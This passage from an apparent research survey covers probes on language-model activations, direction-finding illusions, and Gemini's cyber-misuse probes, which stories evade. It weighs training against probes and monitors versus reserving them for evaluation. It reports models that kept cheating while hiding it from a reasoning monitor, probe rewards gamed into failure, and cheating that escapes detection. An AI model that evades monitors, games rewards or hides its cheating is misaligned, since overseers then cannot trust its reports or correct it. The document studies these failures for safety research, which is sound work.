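| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Swap the third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 3 |
| Swap along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2 |
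| Copy the whole activation | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 5 |

The swap along (1, 1, 0) works because the first coordinate differs between the two inputs and the swap transfers part of that difference to the second coordinate. The output is correct, although the third coordinate still holds the old value. The evaluation probe's reading is too low after this swap, which reflects the incomplete edit, but it is also too low after the swap that uses the network's normal pathway.

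Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Each prompt introduces two people, such as Mary and John, then names John again as the giver of some milk and breaks off before the recipient's name. The model should predict "Mary", and it uses the order in which the two names first appear to do so. The researchers used DAS to find a direction that would switch this order. They searched first among the 3,072 hidden entries of one layer's MLP (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately), then in the residual stream. The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

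| Swap | MLP (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |
| DAS direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |

The disconnected part is what later computations ignore. For the MLP, it can be identified exactly, because a weight matrix maps the MLP's 3,072 entries to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues approximated it using three attention heads known to matter for this task.

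In the MLP, one direction had a large effect, but copying the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. Removing the disconnected part of the direction also eliminated most of its effect. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. An evaluation probe in the MLP might not have exposed the problem, because the disconnected part distinguishes the two name orders well and a probe could rely on it. The output and the probe could then both indicate that the edit worked, even though the network doesn't normally use that pathway.

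In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such directions illusions. In the copying network, the third coordinate carries the real signal. When they removed its disconnected part, the change in output fell from 4 to 0.8, so this test would reject the correct direction too.

That figure depends on not rescaling the remaining vector to length one. This network's output responds only to the direction (0, 2, 1), so removing the disconnected part of any direction leaves a vector that points that way. Without rescaling, the swap along (1, 1, 0) keeps a change of 1.6, more than the swap along the correct direction does. With rescaling, both keep the full change of 4. The test cannot identify the correct direction in this small network in either case. Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that the labels in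 their example are somewhat artificial, because rotating the coordinates exchanges the roles of the directions.

Wu and colleagues also consider the effect in GPT-2 Small too weak to matter, because the MLP edit changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of the model contribute to this prediction, so removing almost half of the preference by editing just one of them is important. The result for the whole MLP activation is better evidence than either argument, since it requires no decomposition of the direction. But the MLP could still contain two real signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because they found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

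### Copying the whole activation as a reference

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) study edits that swap in values from another input, and use copying the whole activation as a general reference for them. Copying involves no training, so its effect comes from the network and not from a search for an effective direction. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of swapping along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of copying the whole activation. A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the remaining directions together push the output the opposite way.

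For example, suppose two inputs differ by (1, 0) at some layer and the output responds only to the second coordinate. Copying the whole activation from one input to the other has no effect on the output. Swapping only the component along the diagonal (1, 1) changes the output by 0.5, and swapping only the component along (1, −1) changes it by −0.5. A method that searches for the largest effect will pick the first diagonal, although the difference between these inputs at this layer doesn't affect the output.

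DAS directions often have a larger effect than copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the two in six small language models, at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region, and the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 combinations, DAS had a significant effect but copying the whole activation had none, even when combined with another region of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small.

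Much of the excess comes from the loss used to train DAS. The usual cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the effect grows. At the last activation before the output, the median effect of directions trained this way was 1.64 to 3.00 times the effect of replacing the entire input, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz penalised the squared distance from the correct effect, the median effect was within 3% of the correct one. Emneby and colleagues also trained DAS on a squared error, so the standard they used for birth years should be less inflated.

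Steering with a fixed vector copies no source activation, so the researcher has none to use as a reference. The researcher can still compare the steered activations with natural ones, and measure both the model's output and the reading of an evaluation probe that was not used to choose the vector or its strength.

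## Why selecting a model with a probe differs from training against it

Steering and erasure change a network's activations but not its weights. Developers can also use a probe to influence the weights, either by training several models and keeping one that scores well or by including the score in the training objective. These uses are more likely to make an evaluation probe unreliable than judging a single edit is, because training can change the activations until the probe no longer reads them correctly. The risk depends on how the score influences the weights.

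### Five uses of a probe's score

The table runs from the weakest optimisation of the score to the strongest. The last column lists ways the score can look good while the unwanted behaviour continues.

| Use of the score | What the score changes | How the score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Nothing in the network | Users find inputs that the probe misses |
| Choosing among finished models | Which model the developer keeps | A bad model passes by luck |
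| Rewarding text, scored on a frozen copy | Which text the network writes | The text scores well without being good |
| Rewarding text, scored on the network's own activations | Which text the network writes | As above, or the activations drift away from what the probe was fitted on |
| Sending gradients through the probe | The activations themselves | A small shift along the probe direction lowers the score |

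The last three uses differ in a way that a short calculation makes exact. In reinforcement learning, a network writes many responses, and training makes those with a high reward more probable. Let p(x) be the probability that the network writes text x, and let R(x) be the reward that the probe gives it. The average reward is Σ p(x)R(x), and its gradient with respect to the network's weights has two parts:

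Σ R(x)∇p(x) + Σ p(x)∇R(x)

The sum with ∇p changes how often the network writes each text, while the sum with ∇R changes the score each text receives. If the probe runs on a frozen copy, training can't affect R, so ∇R is zero. If it runs on the network's own activations, ∇R is not zero, but ordinary reinforcement learning leaves that sum out. The activations still shift as the weights change, but only as a by-product. Sending gradients through the probe restores the sum with ∇R.

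The gradient of a linear probe's score with respect to the activation is the weight vector w, so training pushes activations along w, much as steering does. With the earlier unpenalised probe, this would mostly move component B, which the later layers ignore, so the behaviour would barely change. Using a probe direction that the network relies on protects only partly against this, because training can also adjust the later layers to compensate for the shift.

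*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a 2026 forum post, makes the same point informally. A linear probe reads one direction, and gradient descent can rotate that representation much faster than it can rebuild the many circuits across the network that a complicated behaviour depends on. A commenter on the post ranks the last three uses in the same order as the table.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy of Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, to train the model to deal with its own false claims. When a monitoring probe flags a claim, the model writes a response that maintains, retracts or corrects it. The frozen copy of the original model then processes that response, and a probe on the copy's activations estimates whether the response resolved the error. The model in training can affect this estimate only through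 the words it writes.

In the earlier test on long financial texts, most of a hallucination probe's advantage came from the wording of the answers, so a model rewarded by such a probe might still learn to produce the favored wording instead of correct facts. Prasad and colleagues multiply the probe's score by the original model's ratings of legibility and relevance. These ratings discourage gibberish, but they would not catch a fluent, relevant correction that is false.

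### Reading only: the misuse probes for Gemini

Google's public versions of Gemini include probes that only read activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them, which focused on detecting prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. A probe reads activations from a middle layer while Gemini processes the prompt. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system can trigger a countermeasure instead of letting the model continue.

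Kramár and colleagues fitted each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. They also ran an automated search that tried about 2,500 probe designs. This optimisation changed only the probes, not Gemini's weights, so Gemini could not adapt to the probes.

The probe they selected for further study is nonlinear. It passes each token's activation through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over ten-token windows, and takes the highest average. The table compares its errors with those of a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt, and with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the prompts itself.

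| Error | Linear probe (%) | Selected probe (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

The long prompts contain up to about a million tokens, so averaging over all the tokens almost eliminates the signal from a short harmful request. Using the highest-scoring window avoids this. When the selected probe served as a first filter and the 8% of prompts with the least certain scores went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than with either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide.

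Attackers can adapt to a probe even when the network can't. As the last row shows, the selected probe missed more than 40% of the attacks that another model had disguised as stories. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result for a monitor on a different model, Beam. In a replay of attacks on Beam, counting every flagged attack as blocked reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But a replay can't show how attackers would change their methods to get past the monitor.

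### Choosing among models with an imperfect test

The clearest argument for keeping a probe out of training is in a March 2025 forum post by mattmacdermott, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. In its example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intend, and one idea in ten works. The developer also has a test, which could be a probe, that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

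The developer can train a model with a random idea, discard it if it fails, and repeat with another idea until a model passes. Alternatively, the developer can penalise failing the test during training. The post assumes that the test is easy to get around, so that every failing misaligned model has a near neighbour in weight space that is just as misaligned but passes. Training could then turn every failure into a pass without making any model more aligned. For 1,000 models, the numbers are:

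| | Aligned | Misaligned | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Models that pass an untouched test | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Models that pass after training on the test | 100 | 900 | 10% |

In terms of odds, a pass multiplies the odds of alignment by

P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

If the test is not used in training, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. After training on the test, every model passes, so the ratio is 1 and a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

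This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise for it. In the post's version, a developer wants property A and notices that A is likely when measure B holds. The developer then optimises for B, but gets A only as often as before. Drawing new models until B holds avoids this problem, because the models that pass are still a fair sample of those for which B holds.

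The post compares selecting a model with a probe and training against the probe to two ways of finding a French speaker to give £1,000,000 to. Asking strangers to translate a sentence will probably find a real French speaker, but putting up a poster that announces the sentence and the prize will attract people who look up the translation.

The 50% follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, but the final 10% does not. According to the post, nobody can be sure which path gradient descent takes, and training might make some of the failing models truly aligned. If training made 49% of the 810 misaligned models that fail the untouched test aligned, and taught the rest to pass while staying misaligned, about 500 of the 1,000 models would be aligned, about the same share as selection gives.

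*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, makes this argument in general terms. Training on a test can raise the share of aligned models by more than it weakens the test, especially early on, before a model's values have settled or it can fake the result.

Selection is also expensive. In the example, 18% of models pass, so the developer trains 5.6 models on average to get one that passes. In the reply's hypothetical, each training run costs $10 billion, and an organisation might be willing to discard only a few.

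Selection also helps much less when few models are aligned to begin with and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a pass raises the probability of alignment from 1% to about 2%. Several tests can help if their errors are independent. Two such tests, each nine times as likely to pass an aligned model as a misaligned one, would together raise the probability from 10% to 90% if a model passed both. But probes fitted on similar data often make the same errors, so the gain from a second probe could be much smaller.

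Whether the training ideas are independent matters even more. A comment on the original post notes that they may succeed or fail together, because alignment may be easy or hard in general. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure is evidence that nothing on the list works, so a model that passes on the second attempt has a 10% chance of being aligned, and one that passes on the third has about a 1% chance. A developer who continues until something passes ends up with an aligned model 10% of the time, even though no model was trained on the test.

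### How repeated selection becomes training

Real developers use the scores of earlier models to decide what to try next, rather than drawing ideas at random, and they usually want the highest score, not just a passing one. mattmacdermott accepts this, but argues that much of validation still consists of trying things until one works, and that overfitting to a validation set is a much smaller problem in practice than overfitting to training data.

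Selection passes much less information from the probe to the weights than training does, which gives some support to this view. Choosing one of 16 finished models conveys at most log₂16 = 4 bits, while a gradient step supplies a number for every weight in the network. But selection adds up over many rounds. If a developer makes 16 variants of a model, keeps the one with the best probe score, and repeats the process with that one, they are running an evolutionary algorithm with the probe score as its objective. This can find models that the probe misjudges without using gradients.

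*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares the process to natural selection. In each round, training creates new bad behaviours and the developer removes the ones that a technique catches, so the ones it misses survive.

Repairing the training tasks can have a similar effect. If a probe detects that a model is cheating on some coding tasks, the developer can fix them, return to an earlier copy of the model and train again. Training never rewards a low probe score, so undetected cheating would arise only by chance. But the developer repairs only the tasks where the probe detected cheating, so the model can still exploit the others. OpenAI raised this concern about monitoring a model's written reasoning, though it had found no empirical evidence of the effect.

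A developer can also train on a measure by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that there are many ways for training to put pressure on properties a company meant to hold out. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) Relying on a promise to keep a probe out of training therefore requires good records of how its scores were used.

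### The case for never training on some measures

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the methods they use to inspect how the model produced it. Training on such a method teaches the model to defeat it, so developers lose the method when they need it most. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who likewise wants companies not to train a model's written reasoning to look nice, so that researchers can study how training shapes the model's thinking.

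A comment on a later forum post extends the argument to activations: "we need interpretability tools to be our held-out test set for alignment". Another comment explains that developers can still check a model's written reasoning after training on its behaviour, and its activations after training on its reasoning, but may have nothing left to check after training on its activations.

The position depends on the premise that training on a measure produces evasion instead of improvement. Mowshowitz's main evidence is an OpenAI experiment in which a monitor read a model's reasoning and penalised signs of cheating. After a little training, the model was more capable and cheated no more than before, but after further training it kept cheating without mentioning it, and the monitor no longer caught it. The experiment supports the premise for extensive training against a text monitor, but doesn't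 show how much training against a probe would make the probe unreliable.

The position also assumes that the test is worth holding in reserve. If aligned and misaligned models are equally likely to pass it, reserving it gains nothing. This is a serious objection to reserving present probes, because many lie-detection probes failed the stress tests described earlier. The objection is weaker for future probes, which might be more accurate if training has not made the activations harder to read.

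### The case for deciding by method and target

Neel Nanda, who worked on both the Othello and the Gemini probes, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026) that the danger depends on how developers train and what they train for. All training optimises an imperfect proxy, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to accept behaviour as a proxy but forbid activations. Using a probe to train a model to write tidier code would probably harm later audits less than using one to train it against deception.

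Nanda is more worried about refitting the probe during training, for example every 100 steps. After a model is trained against one fixed probe, a new probe may still find the property in another direction. Regular refitting trains the model against each new direction too, so the property may end up in a form that no linear probe can read.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that rewarding the attempts an accurate probe doesn't flag as cheating mostly reinforces honest work. If a model makes 32 attempts at a task and the probe detects cheating in 16, very few of the other 16 can be cheats that it missed.

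The premise holds at the start of training, but it can fail later if undetected cheating earns more reward than honest work. Suppose 1,000 attempts include 500 honest ones, 475 detected cheats and 25 undetected cheats. Each round of training halves the detected cheats relative to honest attempts, and increases the undetected ones by 20% because they complete more tasks. Cheating falls from 50% of attempts to 13% after five rounds, then rises to 24% after ten and 66% after twenty, nearly all of it undetected. If undetected cheating earns no more reward than honest work, cheating falls to about 5% and stays there. This fits Nanda's view that a probe needs to be robust only in proportion to how strongly training favours the bad behaviour.

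The ordering by optimisation strength is also open to dispute. A commenter on Nanda's post guesses that using a probe's output as a reward could do wider damage than passing gradients through the probe, because gradients may make only that probe unreliable, while rewards may train a model to avoid many probes at once.

### Goodfire's case for guiding training

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, wants to use them to control what a model learns. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) concedes that naively sending gradients through a probe trains the model to fool the probe. The company instead proposes avoiding "fighting backprop", meaning that developers should not try to stop a model from learning something that the training data keeps reinforcing.

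Goodfire gives the example of training a model on text that solves maths problems in pirate slang. Deleting the pirate direction from each gradient update fails because the model learns to represent the slang another way, much as a property can survive after one probe direction is erased. Goodfire says other algorithms can separate learning the maths from learning the slang, and cites as an early success the frozen-copy method of Prasad and colleagues, who work at the company.

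That success supports the premise that a probe can guide training without gradients passing through it, but only for one behaviour, one model and 360 training steps. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more optimisation might change the result. Hallucination may also be an easy case, since a model gains less from hiding a false claim than it can from hiding that it cheated on a task.

Goodfire also proposes using tools that need little compute during training and reserving different ones that need more for testing. This works only if training against one set leaves the other accurate. The company notes that many tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent information, which limits how different the two sets can be. It calls all such solutions hypothetical for now. Researchers could check this directly by training against one tool and measuring how much worse the others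 become at detecting the behaviour that remains.

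## Whether evaluation probes stay accurate after training

Developers who keep a probe out of training rely on it to work on the finished model. Training changes both the activations that the probe reads and the text that the model writes, so the probe can lose accuracy even if the model was never trained against it. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how much.

### Moved representations and changed outputs

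A probe that separates toxic replies from harmless ones in the original model may fail to do so after training. One possible cause is that the trained network computes different activations for the same text, so the probe direction no longer matches the difference between the classes. Another is that the model's replies have changed. If its toxic replies now resemble its harmless ones more closely, even the original network would give the two similar activations.

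An experiment can detect one cause, the other or a mixture, depending on which text and which network it uses.

| Text | Network that supplies the activations | What a lower score can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Written before training | Trained model | Moved representations |
| Written by the trained model | Frozen copy of the original | Changed outputs |
| Written by the trained model | Trained model | Either cause, or both |

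A probe that monitors a model in use is in the situation of the last row.

### The separation measure d′

Some of these experiments report d′ (d-prime), the distance between the average scores of two classes in units of their spread:

d′ = (m₊ − m₋) / s

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average probe scores of positive and negative examples, and s is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, the difference between a random positive score and a random negative one has mean d′s and standard deviation s√2. It is positive with probability

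AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, a d′ of 2 to 0.92 and a d′ of 3 to 0.98. AUROC therefore understates losses near the top of its range. Falling from 3 to 2 costs only 0.06, while falling from 2 to 1 costs 0.16.

Neither measure changes when all scores shift by the same amount. Suppose positives average 2, negatives average 0, the spread is 1, and a monitor flags every score above 1. The monitor catches 84% of the positives. If training lowers every score by 2, d′ is still 2, but the monitor catches only 16%. The probe still ranks examples as well as before, but someone has to reset the threshold.

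### Training that ignores the probe

Developers usually turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into a chat or reasoning model by training it further. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether probes for harmful requests still work after this step. Tsatsos trained the probes on four base models, using prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in "How can I kill a Python process?" The probes were then applied unchanged to versions of those models that DeepSeek had trained further on about 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1. Each base model and its further-trained version received the same prompts, so only a change in the model's representations could lower a probe's score.

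| Base model | Rotation of the difference of means | Old probe, base model | Old probe, successor | Refitted probe, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

The old probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.011, although the difference of means rotated by more than 30°. Directions for unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts. On the developers' own chat models, the old probes' AUROC changed by between −0.006 and +0.027.

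A probe loses little accuracy from a rotation of this size. If both classes form round Gaussian clouds and rotation by an angle θ is the only change, the old probe's d′ is cos θ times that of a refitted probe. For the Llama successor, the refitted probe's AUROC of 0.930 corresponds to a d′ of 2.09. Multiplying by cos 35.1° (0.82) gives a d′ of 1.71, or an AUROC of 0.89, close to the measured 0.897. Across the four models, the old probes kept between 88% and 98% of the separation, more than their angles predicted, perhaps because part of the rotation lies in directions that the probes' weights ignore.

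The thresholds held up less well. A second set of prompts contained harmless requests that sound dangerous. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of these in the base models and 38% to 68% in the successors. A developer who checked only AUROC would have missed this increase in false alarms.

How well a probe transfers also depends on which token it reads. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) fitted probes on six base models and their post-trained versions to tell German texts written by people from texts written by AI. Probes that read the text's own tokens transferred with an average loss of at most 0.15 in d′. Many of these probes were already at the maximum measurable score, which can hide a loss, but on short chat messages, where scores were below the maximum, no model lost more than 0.16. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average loss in the upper third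 of the layers was between 0.7 and 1.9. A drop in d′ from 2 to 1 would lower the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.76. Evaluation probes often read this last token, so they may lose more accuracy than the results on the text's own tokens suggest.

A probe can score lower after training even if it still works, because training may have changed the property it measures. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that treat invented companies and products as real. They then applied truth probes from the unmodified model to statements about whether various people and things exist. On Qwen3-14B, the AUROC for separating real from fictional fell from 0.84 to 0.65. The model's answers also changed, with the probability that it called Harry Potter real rising from 1% to 55%. A probe that accurately read the model's new belief would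 therefore also disagree with the old labels.

The results on Llama-3.3-70B complicate this explanation. The gap between the model's realness ratings for real and fictional entities also shrank, from 86.5 to 50.3 points, but the probes' AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. Either the probes missed a change in what the model represents, or its answers changed without a matching change in the representation, and the experiment can't determine which.

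A change in prompt length can also make a probe fail. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) adapts a model to a task by tuning its prompt, then reuses probes fitted under the original prompt. The probes scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on the original activations and between 0.16 and 0.73 on the adapted ones. Padding of the same length lowered the scores similarly. Developers should therefore rule out formatting changes before attributing a probe's failure to training.

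### Toxicity training with probes in three roles

In the experiments described so far, no probe influenced the training. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) used probes as a training signal, then compared three groups of probes: those used in training, held-out probes fitted beforehand on other examples, and probes refitted on the trained model. The model was Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without alignment training, and its task was to reply to toxic online comments.

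For preference training, the untrained model wrote five replies to each comment. A probe, the average of ten probes or an ordinary text classifier picked the least and most toxic replies. Wehner and Fritz then trained the model to make the least toxic reply more probable than the most toxic one. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to reproduce the toxic comments. The loss included the probe's toxicity score, and gradients passed through the probe. When they used ten probes, they rotated through them one at a time.

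| Training | Signal | Toxic replies (share) | Training probes | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Text classifier | 0.11 | | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference | One probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference | Ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised | No penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised | One probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
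| Supervised | Ten probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The last three columns give AUROC. Before training, the share of toxic replies was 0.23 in the preference experiment and 0.22 in the supervised one.

Preference training reduced toxicity whichever signal chose the replies. Surprisingly, the held-out probes stayed more accurate when probes had chosen the replies than when the text classifier had. In supervised fine-tuning, the penalty prevented little of the rise in toxicity. The probes used in the loss were slightly less accurate than after training without a penalty, by 0.032 for the single probe and 0.016 for the ten probes.

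Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training encourages the model to keep the features the probes use, because it has to distinguish the replies the probes ranked higher. But the probes scored the replies only once, before training, so the model learned only from pairs of texts, as it did when the classifier chose the pairs. Any difference between the two cases must therefore come from which texts were chosen.

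Part of the gap may arise because the text classifier that supplied the labels for the AUROCs also guided the training in the first row of the table. After such training, the replies it still labels toxic may include more that are mislabeled, and a good toxicity probe would give those low toxicity scores.

All the results come from one random seed, and Wehner and Fritz call them noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 0.11 and 0.15 is four replies. If the AUROCs come from the same 100 replies, only 11 were toxic in the classifier condition, and the standard error of an AUROC near 0.87 would be about 0.07, as large as the difference between 0.866 and 0.938. The experiment shows that training on a probe's preferences need not ruin held-out probes, but it is weak evidence that such training protects them.

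It also can't distinguish changes in the model's representations from changes in its outputs, because the trained model both wrote the replies and supplied the activations. Toxicity is also an easy property to detect, since a text classifier can do it. Held-out probes matter most for properties such as deception, which may not be visible in the text.

### Hallucination rewards from a frozen copy

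Prasad and colleagues tested a larger model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, and a property that is harder to check. They rewarded the model for correcting or retracting its false claims, with a reward that came from probes on a frozen copy of the model. They report a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of that reduction requires the probes to keep running after training.

| Source of the reduction | Points | Needs monitoring at run time |
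|---|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unprompted | 10 | No |
| Corrections inserted in the text prevent later false claims | 35 | Yes |
| Corrections resolve the claims they address | 13 | Yes |

If a developer trained the model this way and then switched the monitoring off, only the first 10 points of the reduction would remain. The other 48 points depend on monitoring, but training also contributed to them by improving the corrections. The untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. The remaining 27 points or so of the full 58 come from training and from choosing the best of 32 candidate corrections, though that choice contributed only slightly.

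Prasad and colleagues checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model by using them to choose the best of 32 corrections, once with activations from the original model and once with activations from the trained one. The success rates were essentially the same, though the test used a single seed. It directly checks whether training moved the representations that the probes read, but because it only ranks candidates, it would not detect a shift that changed all the scores equally.

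Changed outputs need a separate check, so Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, grade the corrections. The share of successful corrections rose during training, so corrections improved as rewards increased. But Gemini had also supplied the labels used to fit the probes, so any consistent errors it made would go unnoticed unless the researchers' manual audits caught them.

The probes were still usable after 360 steps of this training, which is good news for anyone who has the compute to run a second copy of the model during training. In a summary of the work, Prasad and colleagues also conclude that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment doesn't support that comparison. The probes ran on a frozen copy, so changing the trained model's representations could not raise the reward.

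### When training on one measure weakens another

A forum study from July 2026 tested whether training a model against one measure of cheating leaves other measures accurate. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. The reward was the task score minus a suspicion penalty from one measure, either a linear probe or a language model acting as a monitor. The researchers then tested how well all the measures, including those left out of the reward, separated cheating from legitimate solutions.

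The study always ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model. Any loss of accuracy must therefore come from changes in the trained model's outputs, and the study could not have detected whether training changed the model's internal representations.

Sometimes a measure that no training had used still lost accuracy. Training against a probe lowered the d′ of all the language-model monitors, and training against the weaker monitor lowered the d′ of the probes. These effects remained after subtracting the losses in control runs with no penalty. Training against the stronger monitor seemed to improve most other measures. In one run that penalised only a weak monitor, the d′ of a strong monitor fell from 3.75 to 1.25, equivalent to a fall in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.81. It fell because legitimate solutions had come to look more suspicious, so false alarms can also greatly reduce separation.

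The study distinguishes a loss of separation from a fall in the average score of cheating solutions. Falls in average score tended to spread from one measure to another more strongly than losses of separation did. If this result holds, developers could make some reserved measures usable again by resetting their thresholds after training.

The researchers warn against relying on any individual effect. They used one starting model and one set of tasks, and many of the error bars were wide. Their measurements of d′ include only runs in which the model cheated more than 10% of the time at some point. They also can't explain why a measure used in training sometimes lost less accuracy than one left out. The study does show that leaving a probe out of the reward does not guarantee that it stays accurate. The researchers advise developers to have a specific reason, from theory or experiment, to expect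 a measure reserved for evaluation to stay accurate.

The losses tended to build up gradually, so testing the reserved probe several times during training would catch them earlier. But repeated testing brings back the risk of selecting for a good probe score.

### A good predictor that failed as a reward

A high AUROC before training is weak evidence of how a probe will behave as a reward. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic puzzles whose answers a program can check exactly. After the model was trained with this checker as the reward, a probe predicted correct solutions with an AUROC of 0.982. Using the probe to choose among 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

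When the probe replaced the checker as the reward, the probe's average score rose to 0.99, while the accuracy of the model's first answers fell from 55.0% to 23.6%. In the runs that used the exact checker, a probe fitted before training lost only 0.029 in AUROC. Reinforcement learning itself therefore did little harm to probes in this project, and the model's accuracy fell because training optimised the probe's score.

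Prasad and colleagues also rewarded a model with probe scores and saw no collapse. Their reward included separate ratings of legibility and relevance. Their frozen copy stayed the same throughout, whereas Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced theirs with the latest version of the model after each round. The models and tasks also differed, so it is unclear which differences mattered. Yeung and Ramaswamy found that multiplying the probe's score by the exact checker's score prevented the collapse, but this is possible only for tasks that have such a checker.

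### What refitting can repair

When a probe fails after training, researchers can fit a new one on the trained model. This works well if the old direction has only rotated. On the successor models Tsatsos tested, including the chat models, refitting raised AUROC by 0.006 to 0.033. In Wehner and Fritz's supervised experiment, refitted probes scored 0.973, compared with 0.942 for the single probe used in training. They conclude that researchers have little need for many held-out probes when they can refit.

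Refitting a probe doesn't always restore its full performance. Laubrock's refitted probes could still detect authorship information at the last token of the prompt, but in four of the six model families they did so less well than before post-training on at least one set of texts, with d′ falling by 0.38 to 0.90. Some of the information was either no longer at that position or no longer in a form that a linear probe could read.

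A low score for a refitted probe can also be misleading. After preference training with the text classifier, the refitted probes had an AUROC of 0.770, while the old held-out probes had 0.866. If both groups were scored on the same replies, a linear probe could reach at least 0.866 on those activations, since the old probes are also linear. The refitted probes probably had too few toxic examples, because successful training makes the unwanted behaviour rarer. If they were fitted on 500 replies, as the original probes were, about 55 of those were toxic, compared with about 115 before training.

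When training has changed a model's outputs, refitting a probe helps only if the activations at the chosen layer still differ between good and bad cases. For example, if the original probe relied on a telltale word that the model no longer uses, a refitted probe can use another difference, if one remains.

The hardest part of refitting a probe after training is getting correct labels for the trained model's outputs. A classifier can label toxicity and a program can check arithmetic, but a researcher who could reliably label the trained model's statements as deceptive would have much less need for a probe. Refitting is therefore easiest for the properties where a reserved probe is least needed. For deception, researchers usually prompt the model to lie and fit the probe on those examples, but Cooney's probes for prompted lies did much worse on lies that came from training.

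Two checks that take less work can at least show a developer which problem they have. Running the same labelled texts through every new version of the model would show whether its representations have moved and whether the threshold needs resetting. Running the new model's outputs through a frozen copy of the earlier model would help to reveal whether the outputs have changed, provided that someone can label a sample of them.

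### Accurate probes whose directions act differently

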